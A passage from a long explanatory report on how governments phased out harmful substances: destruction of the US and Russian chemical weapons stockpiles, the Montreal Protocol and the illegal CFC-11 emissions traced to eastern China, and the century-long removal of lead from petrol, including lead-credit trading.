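The American programme is older than the treaty. In the mid-1980s, Congress ordered the Defense Department to destroy the existing stockpile by September 1994. The Army chose incineration and began burning weapons in 1990 on Johnston Atoll, in the remote Pacific. The estimates below come from four reports by Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO): *Cost Estimates for Demilitarization and Production* (1985), *Chemical Weapons* (1991), and two titled *Chemical Weapons Disposal* (1995 and 2000).

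| Year | Estimated cost | Expected finish | Share already destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | 1994 | None |
| 1991 | $6.5 billion | 1999 | Under 2% |
| 1995 | $11.9 billion | 2004 | 2% |
| 2000 | $14.9 billion | 2007 for about 90%, uncertain for the rest | 17.7% |

Some of the early slippage came from ordinary trouble with a new kind of plant and from rising wages and prices. But by 1997, the GAO was blaming the lack of agreement between the Defense Department and the affected states and towns over how to destroy the weapons. Many people living near the depots didn't want nerve agent burned there. Craig Williams, who led a citizens' commission at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky, told Rozei that the main difficulty was getting the military to give up incineration, which it had chosen "with no public input".

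The alternative was neutralisation, which breaks the agent down with hot water and caustic chemicals and leaves a much less toxic liquid. The Army already used it on agent stored in bulk containers, but had no proven way to use it on hundreds of thousands of loaded shells and rockets. Congress required the department to test alternatives to incineration, and in 2002 and 2003 the department chose neutralisation for the depots at Pueblo, in Colorado, and Blue Grass. Engineers then had to design, license and build two first-of-a-kind plants. Pueblo began destroying weapons in 2015 and Blue Grass in 2019, several years after the Army finished at its seven other sites.

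At Blue Grass, a second process was supposed to treat the leftover liquid on site, but it proved less safe than its designers had intended. In the Department of Defense's *Senior Officials Host Media Roundtable*, the transcript of a July 2023 briefing, Michael Abaie, who ran the programme, said his staff sent the liquid to a licensed plant elsewhere, which incinerated it. The people of Kentucky avoided having nerve agent burned nearby, but the disposal process still relied on incineration.

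By January 2012 the United States had destroyed nearly 90% of its stockpile, but both it and Russia were about to miss the treaty's final deadline. The other members let both continue as long as they reported their progress, and the United States later committed to finishing by 30 September 2023. One of Abaie's colleagues recalled that in 2018 it was not clear the programme would meet that deadline. Workers at Blue Grass destroyed the last rocket, filled with the nerve agent sarin, on 7 July 2023.

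When a reporter at the briefing asked for the total cost, Abaie gave a figure only for the last tenth of the stockpile, a little over $13.5 billion, and expected another $2 billion to $3 billion for cleaning and closing the plants. The only figures for the whole programme come from the press. Johnson (2023), reporting for NPR, put the total at more than $40 billion, and Slayton (2023), in *US military destroys the last of its chemical weapons*, repeated a *New York Times* figure of $42 billion. Amounts in the Department of Defense's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations* show that Pueblo and Blue Grass destroyed about 2,850 tonnes between them, so the $13.5 billion works out at roughly $4.7 million a tonne. If the press totals are about right, the first nine tenths cost around a quarter as much per tonne.

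It is hard to say whether the change of method was worth the money. Abaie, who was not a neutral judge, said the Army had used incineration safely at the other sites, and the delay left old munitions in storage for another decade. But local opposition was so strong that insisting on incinerators might not have been quicker. Almost everyone involved wanted to get rid of the weapons, and disagreement about how to do it was enough to add many years and billions of dollars.

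### Russia's programme

Russia had more agent to destroy and less money, but finished almost six years earlier. Interfax's *Russia completes scrapping chemical weapons* dates Russia's programme to 1996 and its first plant, at Gorny near Saratov, to 2002. Foreign governments helped to pay for the six plants that followed. On 27 September 2017 the OPCW (2017) confirmed that Russia had destroyed all 39,967 tonnes it had declared. *Russia reports destruction of all remaining chemical weapons* (Isachenkov, 2017) gives the cost only as "billions of dollars".

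Russia relied mainly on neutralisation, so the method itself cannot be why the Americans took so long. The delay probably owed more to their switching to it halfway through and to American permit rules, which officials at the 2023 briefing called the strictest in the world. Local people objected in Russia too, and their protests in 1989 forced the Soviet government to abandon a finished destruction plant at Chapayevsk. Green Cross (2017), an environmental group that had worked with the programme since the 1990s, congratulated Russia but noted that it still had thousands of tons of toxic waste from its plants to clean up.

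### Why governments agreed

People usually give four reasons for destroying the weapons: the stocks were old and dangerous, they were of little use against protected troops, most of the world found chemical weapons abhorrent, and the chemical industry supported the treaty.

The age of the stocks mattered, at least in the United States. GAO's *Chemical Demilitarization* gives the risk of a catastrophic accident as a reason for destroying them, alongside the treaty. But the original American plan was to replace the old weapons. The GAO's 1985 report covered the cost of destroying the old munitions and making new "binary" ones, which keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until firing. The Army made binary shells from 1987 to 1990. Age therefore explains why the United States wanted to get rid of its old stockpile, but not why it decided against a new one.

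The argument about military value explains more. Masks and suits slow trained soldiers down but protect them fairly well, and a change of wind can carry gas back over the army that released it. The two largest possessors also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But gas could still be effective against unprotected people, as Iraq showed in the 1980s when it used mustard and nerve agents against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians. Washington and Moscow also valued these weapons enough to keep them during the Cold War. They agreed to large cuts in 1990, when the war they had been preparing for in Europe had become very unlikely. South Africa had dismantled its nuclear bombs in similar circumstances.

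The influence of public revulsion at gas is harder to judge. The main armies in Europe did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, as the Geneva Protocol required, but fear of retaliation could explain that equally well. The taboo on use had not stopped governments from keeping stocks. It may have done more to persuade the many countries without chemical weapons to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which for them mainly meant agreeing to be inspected. It also made keeping a stockpile harder to defend in public.

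Chemical companies mostly supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. American manufacturers advised on the inspection rules and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, which it did in April 1997 with seven votes to spare. The companies had little to lose by joining, since nerve agents were not a commercial product, and they stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because the Convention restricts trade in the listed chemicals with non-members. Industry support probably explains why such intrusive inspections were politically possible, but it can't explain why armies were willing to give up the weapons.

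Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. American officials believe that North Korea still has a chemical weapons programme. Egypt has long refused to join while Israel has nuclear weapons. This is only a rough test, but North Korea and Egypt would have heard the same moral arguments as everyone else, so their refusal fits best with the idea that governments give up chemical weapons when they think they can be safe without them.

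### What "all declared stocks" leaves out

The 72,304 tonnes do not include weapons that armies lost, buried or left behind. Japan abandoned many of these in China at the end of the Second World War. By the end of January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far, and the OPCW's director-general insisted that nobody should call the period of destruction over until the rest were gone. People also still find old shells on the First World War battlefields of Belgium and France. At Blue Grass, workers were still destroying drained warheads with traces of nerve agent in September 2025, according to a fact sheet on DVIDS, the American military's media service.

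The total also excludes anything a government hid. Syria concealed part of its programme, and the United States accuses Russia of doing the same. In March 2018, just over five months after the OPCW congratulated Russia, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. In August 2020 a similar agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW laboratories confirmed the type of poison in each case. Britain and its allies blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement.

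These poisonings don't show that Russia kept a stockpile fit for war. A small laboratory can make enough agent for a poisoning, and it fits in a perfume bottle. The arms-control specialist Paul Walker told NPR that he was not worried about a member secretly building a large stockpile, because inspectors and satellites could detect it. A few grams would be much harder to detect. In 2019 the members added the Novichok agents to Schedule 1, but this does little to help inspectors find them.

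Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The OPCW has not made its own finding. Its director-general replied that killing anyone with a toxic chemical falls under the Convention, whether the chemical comes from an animal or a laboratory.

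### Tear gas in Ukraine

The best-documented battlefield use outside Syria since 2018 involves CS, a common tear gas. Police forces hold it legally, so destroying the declared weapons did not remove it. According to Western intelligence cited in a Reuters report (Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia*, 2026), Russian troops use it in trench warfare to drive Ukrainian soldiers into the open and then shoot them.

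The OPCW (2024) first confirmed the tear gas CS in samples from the Ukrainian front in November 2024, after two laboratories tested them separately. Two more reports in 2025 had similar results. The OPCW did not assign blame in any of the three reports. According to Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, OPCW staff were tasked with checking whether the grenades came from the front line and had no mandate to trace them further.

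Ukraine's own investigators went further in November 2026, concluding that a Russian drone dropped a CS grenade on border guards near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026). The OPCW judged that the investigators had collected and handled the evidence to OPCW standards, which makes their report harder to dismiss, but it did not decide who was responsible. Ukrainian prosecutors have also named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as the suspect behind at least seven such attacks in the area, but he has not stood trial.

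Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. Its envoy claimed that the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). Russia requested its own OPCW visit in July 2025, and *Следствие везли* (Fenin, 2026) reports that it expects one in 2027.

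There is less evidence for wider claims of chemical weapons use. Ukraine counts more than 14,000 attacks with tear gas or other toxic chemicals since 2022, but outside experts have examined only a handful. The Trench's *Chloropicrin and its alleged use in the Ukrainian war (part 2)* (2024) records that in May 2024 the United States accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The OPCW confirmed only CS, a tear gas, in its three reports. The OPCW has not investigated alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war because it cannot act there on its own initiative and, as of March 2026, no government had sent it a sufficiently substantiated request.

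Since 2018 the OPCW has had a team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks, but only in Syria. The OPCW's member states would have to vote to create one for any other country. On 25 November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using tear gas in Ukraine, and said the next steps must include identifying the perpetrators through the OPCW.

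## How did the world stop making CFCs, and what still leaks?

CFCs were ordinary commercial products, and by the 1980s hundreds of millions of people owned something that contained them. Chemists working for General Motors developed them as refrigerants in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all poisonous and some flammable. CFCs, made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, are so stable that they don't burn or poison anyone in normal use. Manufacturers later used them to propel sprays, blow bubbles into plastic foam and clean circuit boards.

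Because almost nothing near the ground breaks them down, CFCs eventually drift up into the stratosphere, the layer of air that contains most of the planet's ozone. Ozone (O₃) absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. At that height the ultraviolet is strong enough to split a CFC molecule and release a chlorine atom, which then attacks ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

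The second step releases the chlorine atom, which can then react with ozone again. One atom may destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound.

The damage is much worse over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air there, and thin clouds form in that air. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the less reactive chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight easily splits, so when the sun returns in spring, much of the ozone disappears within weeks, creating the ozone hole.

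Molina and Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. World production fell for a while, but other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s production had returned to its earlier level. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had dropped by more than a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before anyone had shown that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Research aircraft were collecting the decisive evidence over Antarctica that month.

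### A treaty that could be tightened

The Montreal Protocol puts a yearly ceiling on how much of these gases each country may produce and how much it may consume. The definitions are simple sums:

production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock

consumption = production + imports − exports

Officials can calculate production and consumption from factory and customs records without tracking individual refrigerators. If the treaty had limited only production, importing countries would have depended on whatever the producers chose to sell them. Factories could have kept producing for countries outside the treaty if it had limited only consumption.

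Governments multiply the tonnage of each gas by its ozone-depletion potential, which is the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11, and then add up the results. The figure for CFC-113, a solvent, is 0.8, so 100 tonnes of it count as 80. Counting the gases together let each country choose which CFCs to cut first. This helped win over Japan, whose electronics firms relied on CFC-113 and had no replacement yet.

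The first limits were modest. Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens (2026), in *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group*, explain the two ways in which members have strengthened them since. Adding a new gas takes an amendment, which countries have to ratify. Tightening the schedule for a gas already on the list takes only an "adjustment", which comes into force automatically. For the main CFCs in developed countries, the schedule changed like this:

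| Where and when agreed | Cuts from the 1986 level | End of production for ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from 1993, 50% from 1998 | No date |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994 | 1996 |

This is close to the "corrigible" decision-making that Collingridge recommended. The governments that met in Montreal disagreed about how serious the damage would be, but they only had to agree on a first step and a way to revise it.

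The treaty's members based the revisions on reports from expert panels that the treaty set up. One panel assesses the science, and another, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, advises on where industry can replace the chemicals and how soon. Many of the second panel's members have been engineers from companies that used the chemicals. Industry lobbyists found it harder to maintain that a change was impossible when a competitor's engineers had just described how they had made it. The treaty's members also allowed some exemptions for essential uses, the best known being asthma inhalers.

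Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year got ten extra years to comply with the Montreal Protocol, and could increase their use in the meantime. China and India still stayed out until the other members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching. Under the final schedule, developing countries had to freeze CFCs in 1999, halve them by 2005 and end them by 2010.

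Setting different phase-out dates for different countries encouraged smuggling. In the mid-1990s CFCs were still legal and cheap to make in some countries, while in the United States they were scarce and heavily taxed. Smugglers brought in thousands of tonnes, often labelled as recycled gas, which was legal to import. In 1997 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed that every country would license its imports and exports.

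The treaty also restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Members may not trade CFCs with them or import their refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. Each new member therefore made staying out more costly for the rest. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), considers the threat of these restrictions central to the treaty's success. His view is difficult to test because all the countries the threat was meant to persuade have joined. The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, and members have rarely had to penalise anyone. According to Sollberger and colleagues, they first suspended a party's trading rights in November 2025. The suspension applies to North Korea's trade in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs do.

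### Did the substitutes come first?

A common explanation for the treaty is that industry already had substitutes and stood to profit from a ban. It usually centres on DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs.

DuPont promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if reliable evidence showed they were harmful, but it fought regulation for another decade. It looked for substitutes while new American rules seemed likely, then largely gave up around 1980, when the rules became less likely. In 1986 it said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it supported an international limit on CFCs. But it still opposed a complete phaseout, and in early March 1988 its chairman told three American senators that the evidence didn't justify one. Later that month a scientific review found that ozone had fallen over the northern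 hemisphere as well, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) stresses the commercial advantages of a phase-out for DuPont. CFCs were a cheap commodity that many firms could make, and they accounted for only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. The substitutes would be harder to make and sell for several times as much, which favoured large companies with good laboratories. DuPont also feared that the United States would regulate alone and leave European competitors free to keep making CFCs, so an international treaty suited it better than a national law.

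Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that CFC substitutes mostly resulted from regulation. Chemists had known since the 1970s which compounds might work, but nobody had tested them properly for toxicity or built full-size plants to make them. Manufacturers began a joint testing programme only after the treaty was signed. The most important new refrigerant, HFC-134a, went into large-scale production around 1990.

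The dates support Parson's account, because DuPont's research rose and fell with the threat of regulation. That pattern is hard to explain if a profitable substitute was waiting. But Maxwell and Briscoe are probably right about why DuPont preferred a treaty once it expected some kind of regulation. Governments in 1987 only needed good reason to think that industry could develop substitutes, not products already on sale. DuPont's own estimate of five years gave them that reason.

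Industry also replaced much of its CFC use without DuPont's chemistry, and more cheaply than most people had expected. Makers of sprays switched to propane and butane, which are cheaper than CFCs. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small Florida firm announced a circuit-board cleaner made partly from orange peel. Other electronics companies changed their soldering so that the boards no longer needed cleaning.

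Governments also had reasons to act beyond the availability of substitutes. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites a US government estimate that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had.

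Halons are still used where substitutes are hard to find. These bromine compounds put out fires without harming people or electronics. Developed countries stopped making them for ordinary uses in 1994, but civil aircraft still carry halon 1301 from old stocks and recycling. Sollberger and colleagues report that the treaty's members were again discussing its use in aviation in July 2026.

HCFCs replaced CFCs in many uses, but developing countries must also stop making and using them by 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment until 2040. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), another substitute, don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the members agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut them too. Companies are now replacing HFCs with hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down within days or weeks.

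### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

CFC-11 was the usual gas for blowing insulating foam. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that emissions of the gas had grown, even though governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Without new production, emissions should have come only from old foam and equipment, and should have been shrinking.

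The evidence came from air samples that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collects at remote sites. Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 it fell by only 1.0. In its simplest form, the calculation that turns concentrations into emissions is

d*M*/d*t* = *E* − *M*/*τ*

where *M* is the mass of CFC-11 in the air, *E* is the amount emitted each year and *τ* is how long the gas lasts on average, here 57.5 years. During the first period the atmosphere held roughly 5.8 million tonnes, so about 100,000 tonnes should have broken down each year. The total shrank by only about 50,000 tonnes a year, which means that about 50,000 tonnes of new gas were entering the air. A more detailed model, which divides the atmosphere into three boxes, gave 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for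 2014–2016. The increase was 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

Slower breakdown in the stratosphere would have had a similar effect on the global total, so Montzka and colleagues looked for other signs of new emissions. Most CFC-11 comes from the northern hemisphere and takes time to mix into the south. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres grew by 50% after 2012, and changes in air circulation could not reproduce this growth in their simulations. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall together with two industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities. But the simulations suggested that circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

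Old foam was an unlikely source because it would have had to leak about twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier, for no obvious reason. The paper concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again without reporting it.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, located much of the source. They used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which measure the air many times a day and can pick up short bursts of pollution. Weather models showed where the air in each burst had been. The researchers then looked for the map of emissions that best fitted all the bursts together, in effect solving

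*y* = *Hx* + error

where *y* is the list of measured increases, *x* the unknown emissions from each area, and *H* the weather model's estimate of how strongly each area affects each measurement. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

Foam-making was a likely use for the new CFC-11. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using the gas, largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected foam makers and closed illegal producers. Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that by 2019 the region's annual emissions had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes, to slightly below their level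 before the increase. Global emissions also fell. However, much of the illegal gas is still inside foam. Park and colleagues estimated that the new production had increased the CFC-11 stored in eastern China by up to about 110,000 tonnes, which will leak for decades.

Rigby and colleagues attribute at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China. Nobody has traced the rest. Some of it may reflect changes in atmospheric circulation, and some may have come from places the stations could not observe, including most of India, Africa and South America. The treaty's members have discussed filling these gaps ever since. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they again failed to agree on new monitoring stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

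The detection of illegal CFC-11 production is encouraging, but it depended on the gas lasting for decades, mixing around the whole planet and having no natural source. Scientists had also been measuring it since the 1970s for other reasons. Even so, the illegal production probably went on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The treaty's scientific panel assesses the ozone layer every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, as Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme have released the executive summary of the next assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2026*, and the full report is due at the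 end of the year.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of this recovery. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to the WMO (2026). The ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes that year, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season.

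Chlorine levels didn't jump between those two years. NOAA (2026) attributes the large hole to an unusually strong polar vortex, which kept a wider area cold enough for the ozone-destroying clouds. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole could have been up to about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels. He also noted that the hole has been forming later in the season in recent years, which is a better sign of healing than its size in a single spring.

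### The feedstock exemption

The treaty's definition of production leaves out any gas that a factory uses up as feedstock for another chemical. This made sense if very little escaped. In the 1990s the technology panel estimated that well-run plants lost about 0.5% of what they produced, and experts expected feedstock use to decline because feedstocks were then used mainly to make CFCs.

Both expectations proved wrong. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that feedstock use of ozone-depleting substances grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. It puts the usual leakage at 3.6% of production, of which 2.5 percentage points escape during manufacture, 0.5 during distribution and 0.6 while other factories convert the chemical. If these figures held for every feedstock, leakage in 2024 would be about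 19 times the amount calculated by applying the earlier 0.5% estimate to feedstock use in 2000.

Atmospheric measurements first showed that carbon tetrachloride, once the main raw material for CFC-11 and CFC-12, was still escaping at tens of thousands of tonnes a year after 2010, far more than known sources could explain. Scientists raised their estimate of its leakage rate to 4.3% to account for the difference. For most other feedstocks, two independent methods agree fairly well. Comparing measured emissions with reported production gave a leakage rate of 2% to 4%, and adding up estimates for each industrial stage gave 3.6%.

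Much of the growth comes from making useful products, including some that help the climate. Factories use carbon tetrachloride to make HFOs, the refrigerants now replacing HFCs. They use HCFC-142b to make a plastic for electric-car batteries, and HCFC-22 to make non-stick coatings. A blanket ban on feedstocks would affect all of these products.

Reimann and colleagues compared three futures by asking when the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere outside the polar regions would fall back to their 1980 level:

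| Leakage from 2024 onwards | Emissions in 2050, as tonnes of CFC-11 | Return to the 1980 level |
|---|---|---|
| Present rates, usually 3.6% | 63,000 | 2073 |
| 0.5%, as once assumed | 30,000 | 2066 |
| None | 15,000 | 2065 |

The 2022 assessment also gives 2066 as its date for Antarctica, but the 2066 here measures something else. Ozone outside the polar regions should recover well before chlorine levels do, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone.

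Stopping the leaks completely would bring the date forward by only one year compared with 0.5% leakage. Nearly all the benefit would therefore come from running every plant as well as experts once assumed, and carbon tetrachloride is the most important target. The seven-year delay is less certain than the leakage rates because it depends on future demand. In the main projection, carbon tetrachloride production grows by 4% a year until 2034 and then levels off. Under other assumptions, the chlorine and bromine return to their 1980 level between 2072 and 2077.

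Governments have known about the exemption from the start. In 1990 they urged one another to reduce feedstock emissions, and in 2024 they adopted a decision on minimising them, but the treaty still sets no limit on them. In November 2025 they postponed a further decision. A year later, in Kigali, they adopted 22 decisions, but the Ozone Secretariat's summary describes none about feedstocks.

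## Why did it take a century to remove lead from petrol?

Refiners added lead to petrol to stop engine knock, which happens when some of the fuel in a cylinder explodes too early. Knock wastes power and limits how far an engine can compress its fuel. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's General Motors (GM) team, which later developed CFCs, found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol prevented knock. According to Kovarik, a penny's worth was enough for a gallon.

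Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in 1922 the US Public Health Service asked GM whether leaded petrol might threaten public health. Midgley replied that the company had thought seriously about this but had no experimental data. In October 1924, workers making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent, and at least five died. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of the fuel. The public health historians Rosner and Markowitz show that scientists, officials and company leaders were all well aware of the danger at the time, although *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) attributes the early use of lead partly to ignorance of its dangers.

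Nobody knew whether the small amounts of lead in exhaust would harm the public. In 1925 the Public Health Service asked six medical experts to find out, and gave them about seven months. They reviewed tests on people who worked in garages and filling stations, which found slight damage to some red blood cells but no obvious poisoning. To estimate everyone else's exposure, they relied on a laboratory test by Ethyl, the company GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive. The test suggested that most of the lead stayed in the engine. The experts reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and wanted the research to continue.

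The companies also told the government that there was no substitute for lead. Kovarik shows that they knew this was false, because Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knock. Petrol containing 10–20% alcohol worked about as well as leaded petrol, and drivers in other countries already used it. So refiners had substitutes for lead from the beginning, whereas industry had to develop several of the main substitutes for CFCs. But lead was cheaper, and GM expected to make more money from it.

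### Company science

For the next forty years, most research on lead and health came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, who ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe argued that people had always had some lead in their bodies, that the body could get rid of it, and that it did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) for adults. Because he looked mainly for symptoms a doctor could see in an examination, his studies could not have detected a small loss of intelligence in children.

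The first serious challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. He found that lead from the air, clothes and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. Earlier researchers had not noticed this contamination and had mistaken modern pollution for the natural level. In 1965 Patterson wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. If he was right, Kehoe had shown that lead was common but not that it was natural. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job, but later measurements of Arctic ice confirmed his findings.

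In the 1970s, the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman supplied the evidence about children. Lead in blood mainly reflects recent exposure, so he measured it in schoolchildren's milk teeth, where it accumulates over years. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, even after he allowed for differences such as family background. A scientist working with the lead industry accused him of manipulating his data, but two official reviews cleared him.

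### A device that lead ruins

By then the United States had already begun removing lead, at first because it disabled catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut three other pollutants in exhaust by 90%. GM preferred to do this with a catalytic converter, in which carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen on a thin layer of platinum to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead coats the platinum and stops these reactions, so GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed petrol without lead.

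The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required most filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974. New cars with catalytic converters had filler openings too narrow for leaded-petrol nozzles. Owners of older cars could keep buying leaded petrol until they scrapped them, so hardly anyone had to give anything up.

The EPA also limited lead on health grounds. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe drafting that rule in their first full-time jobs. They recall that colleagues expected them to fail and that a lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid post. Opponents said the rule was unnecessary because leaded petrol would disappear along with the old cars. The EPA answered that children would breathe and swallow lead in the meantime, and that someone might invent an engine that ran on leaded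 fuel and still met the exhaust limits.

The EPA based its case on evidence other than Patterson's work. His results were hard to connect to any particular amount of lead in petrol, and the industry had spent years attacking them. Its first proposal, in 1972, relied on a formula linking lead in air to lead in blood, which independent scientists criticised. The final rule of December 1973 rested on a wider range of evidence, including studies of lead in roadside dirt and household dust. Ethyl sued and won at first, but in 1976 the full appeals court upheld the rule, holding that the law let the EPA act before it could prove actual harm.

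Newell and Rogers report that the limits on refiners accounted for about 36% of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988, and the replacement of old cars accounted for the rest. Converters therefore contributed more to the fall than the limits did. But the limits still kept over half a million tons of lead out of the air, and they gave countries whose cars had no converters a reason to remove lead.

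### Trading lead

In 1981 the Reagan administration planned to loosen the limits on lead in petrol. Many refiners had opposed the limits for years, but Loeb's *Leading the Charge* notes that a good number now opposed loosening them. Large refiners had already paid for equipment that raised octane without lead, and didn't want to compete with small refineries that still had exemptions. New government evidence about lead and health also made loosening the limits harder to defend. In 1982 the EPA tightened the rules instead, and made the change easier for refiners to accept by letting them trade rights to use lead.

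The earlier limit was an average over all petrol, so a refiner could meet it by making more unleaded. From November 1982 the limit applied to leaded petrol alone, at 1.1 grams per gallon. It fell to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986. A refiner's credits for each quarter were

credits = (limit − average lead per leaded gallon) × leaded gallons made

A negative result meant that the refiner had to buy credits. Here is an example with invented volumes, under the limit of 1.1 grams:

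| | Leaded petrol made (million gallons) | Lead per gallon (grams) | Lead used (million grams) | Lead allowed (million grams) | Credits (million grams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refiner A | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 110 | +30 |
| Refiner B | 60 | 1.6 | 96 | 66 | −30 |
| Together | 160 | 1.1 | 176 | 176 | 0 |

Refiner B buys A's 30 million credits, and together they meet the limit exactly. Credits usually cost less than a cent a gram at the time, so B would have paid under $300,000 and put off buying new equipment.

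During 1985 refiners could also bank credits, which they had until the end of 1987 to use. Suppose a refiner made 100 million gallons of leaded petrol in the last quarter of 1985 with 0.3 grams of lead in each, when the limit was 0.5. It could bank the unused 20 million grams. If it made the same amount in the first quarter of 1986, the new limit of 0.1 grams would allow it 10 million grams, and the banked credits would raise that to 30 million, enough to stay at 0.3 grams per gallon for three more months. Banking didn't reduce the total amount of lead, but it brought some of the cuts forward and made a very steep drop in the limit manageable.

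Refiners banked rights to 10.6 billion grams of lead, and by mid-1987 over half of the lead they used was covered by traded rights. Newell and Rogers estimate that banking alone saved more than $225 million. The saving from trading is less certain because the EPA never collected complete price records.

The scheme was also easy to cheat. Because credits depended on gallons produced, anyone who blended alcohol into leaded petrol could earn them. Mixing 10 gallons of alcohol into 90 gallons of petrol at the 1.1-gram limit gave 100 gallons containing 99 grams of lead, when the rules allowed 110. By early 1986, about 600 of these blenders, mostly large service stations, were reporting trades, alongside about 250 ordinary refineries. Their reports were full of errors, and some sellers claimed credits for petrol that did not exist. A false credit might be traded several times before anyone noticed.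 The EPA began auditing refiners, and in 1987 it proposed penalties of more than $54 million.

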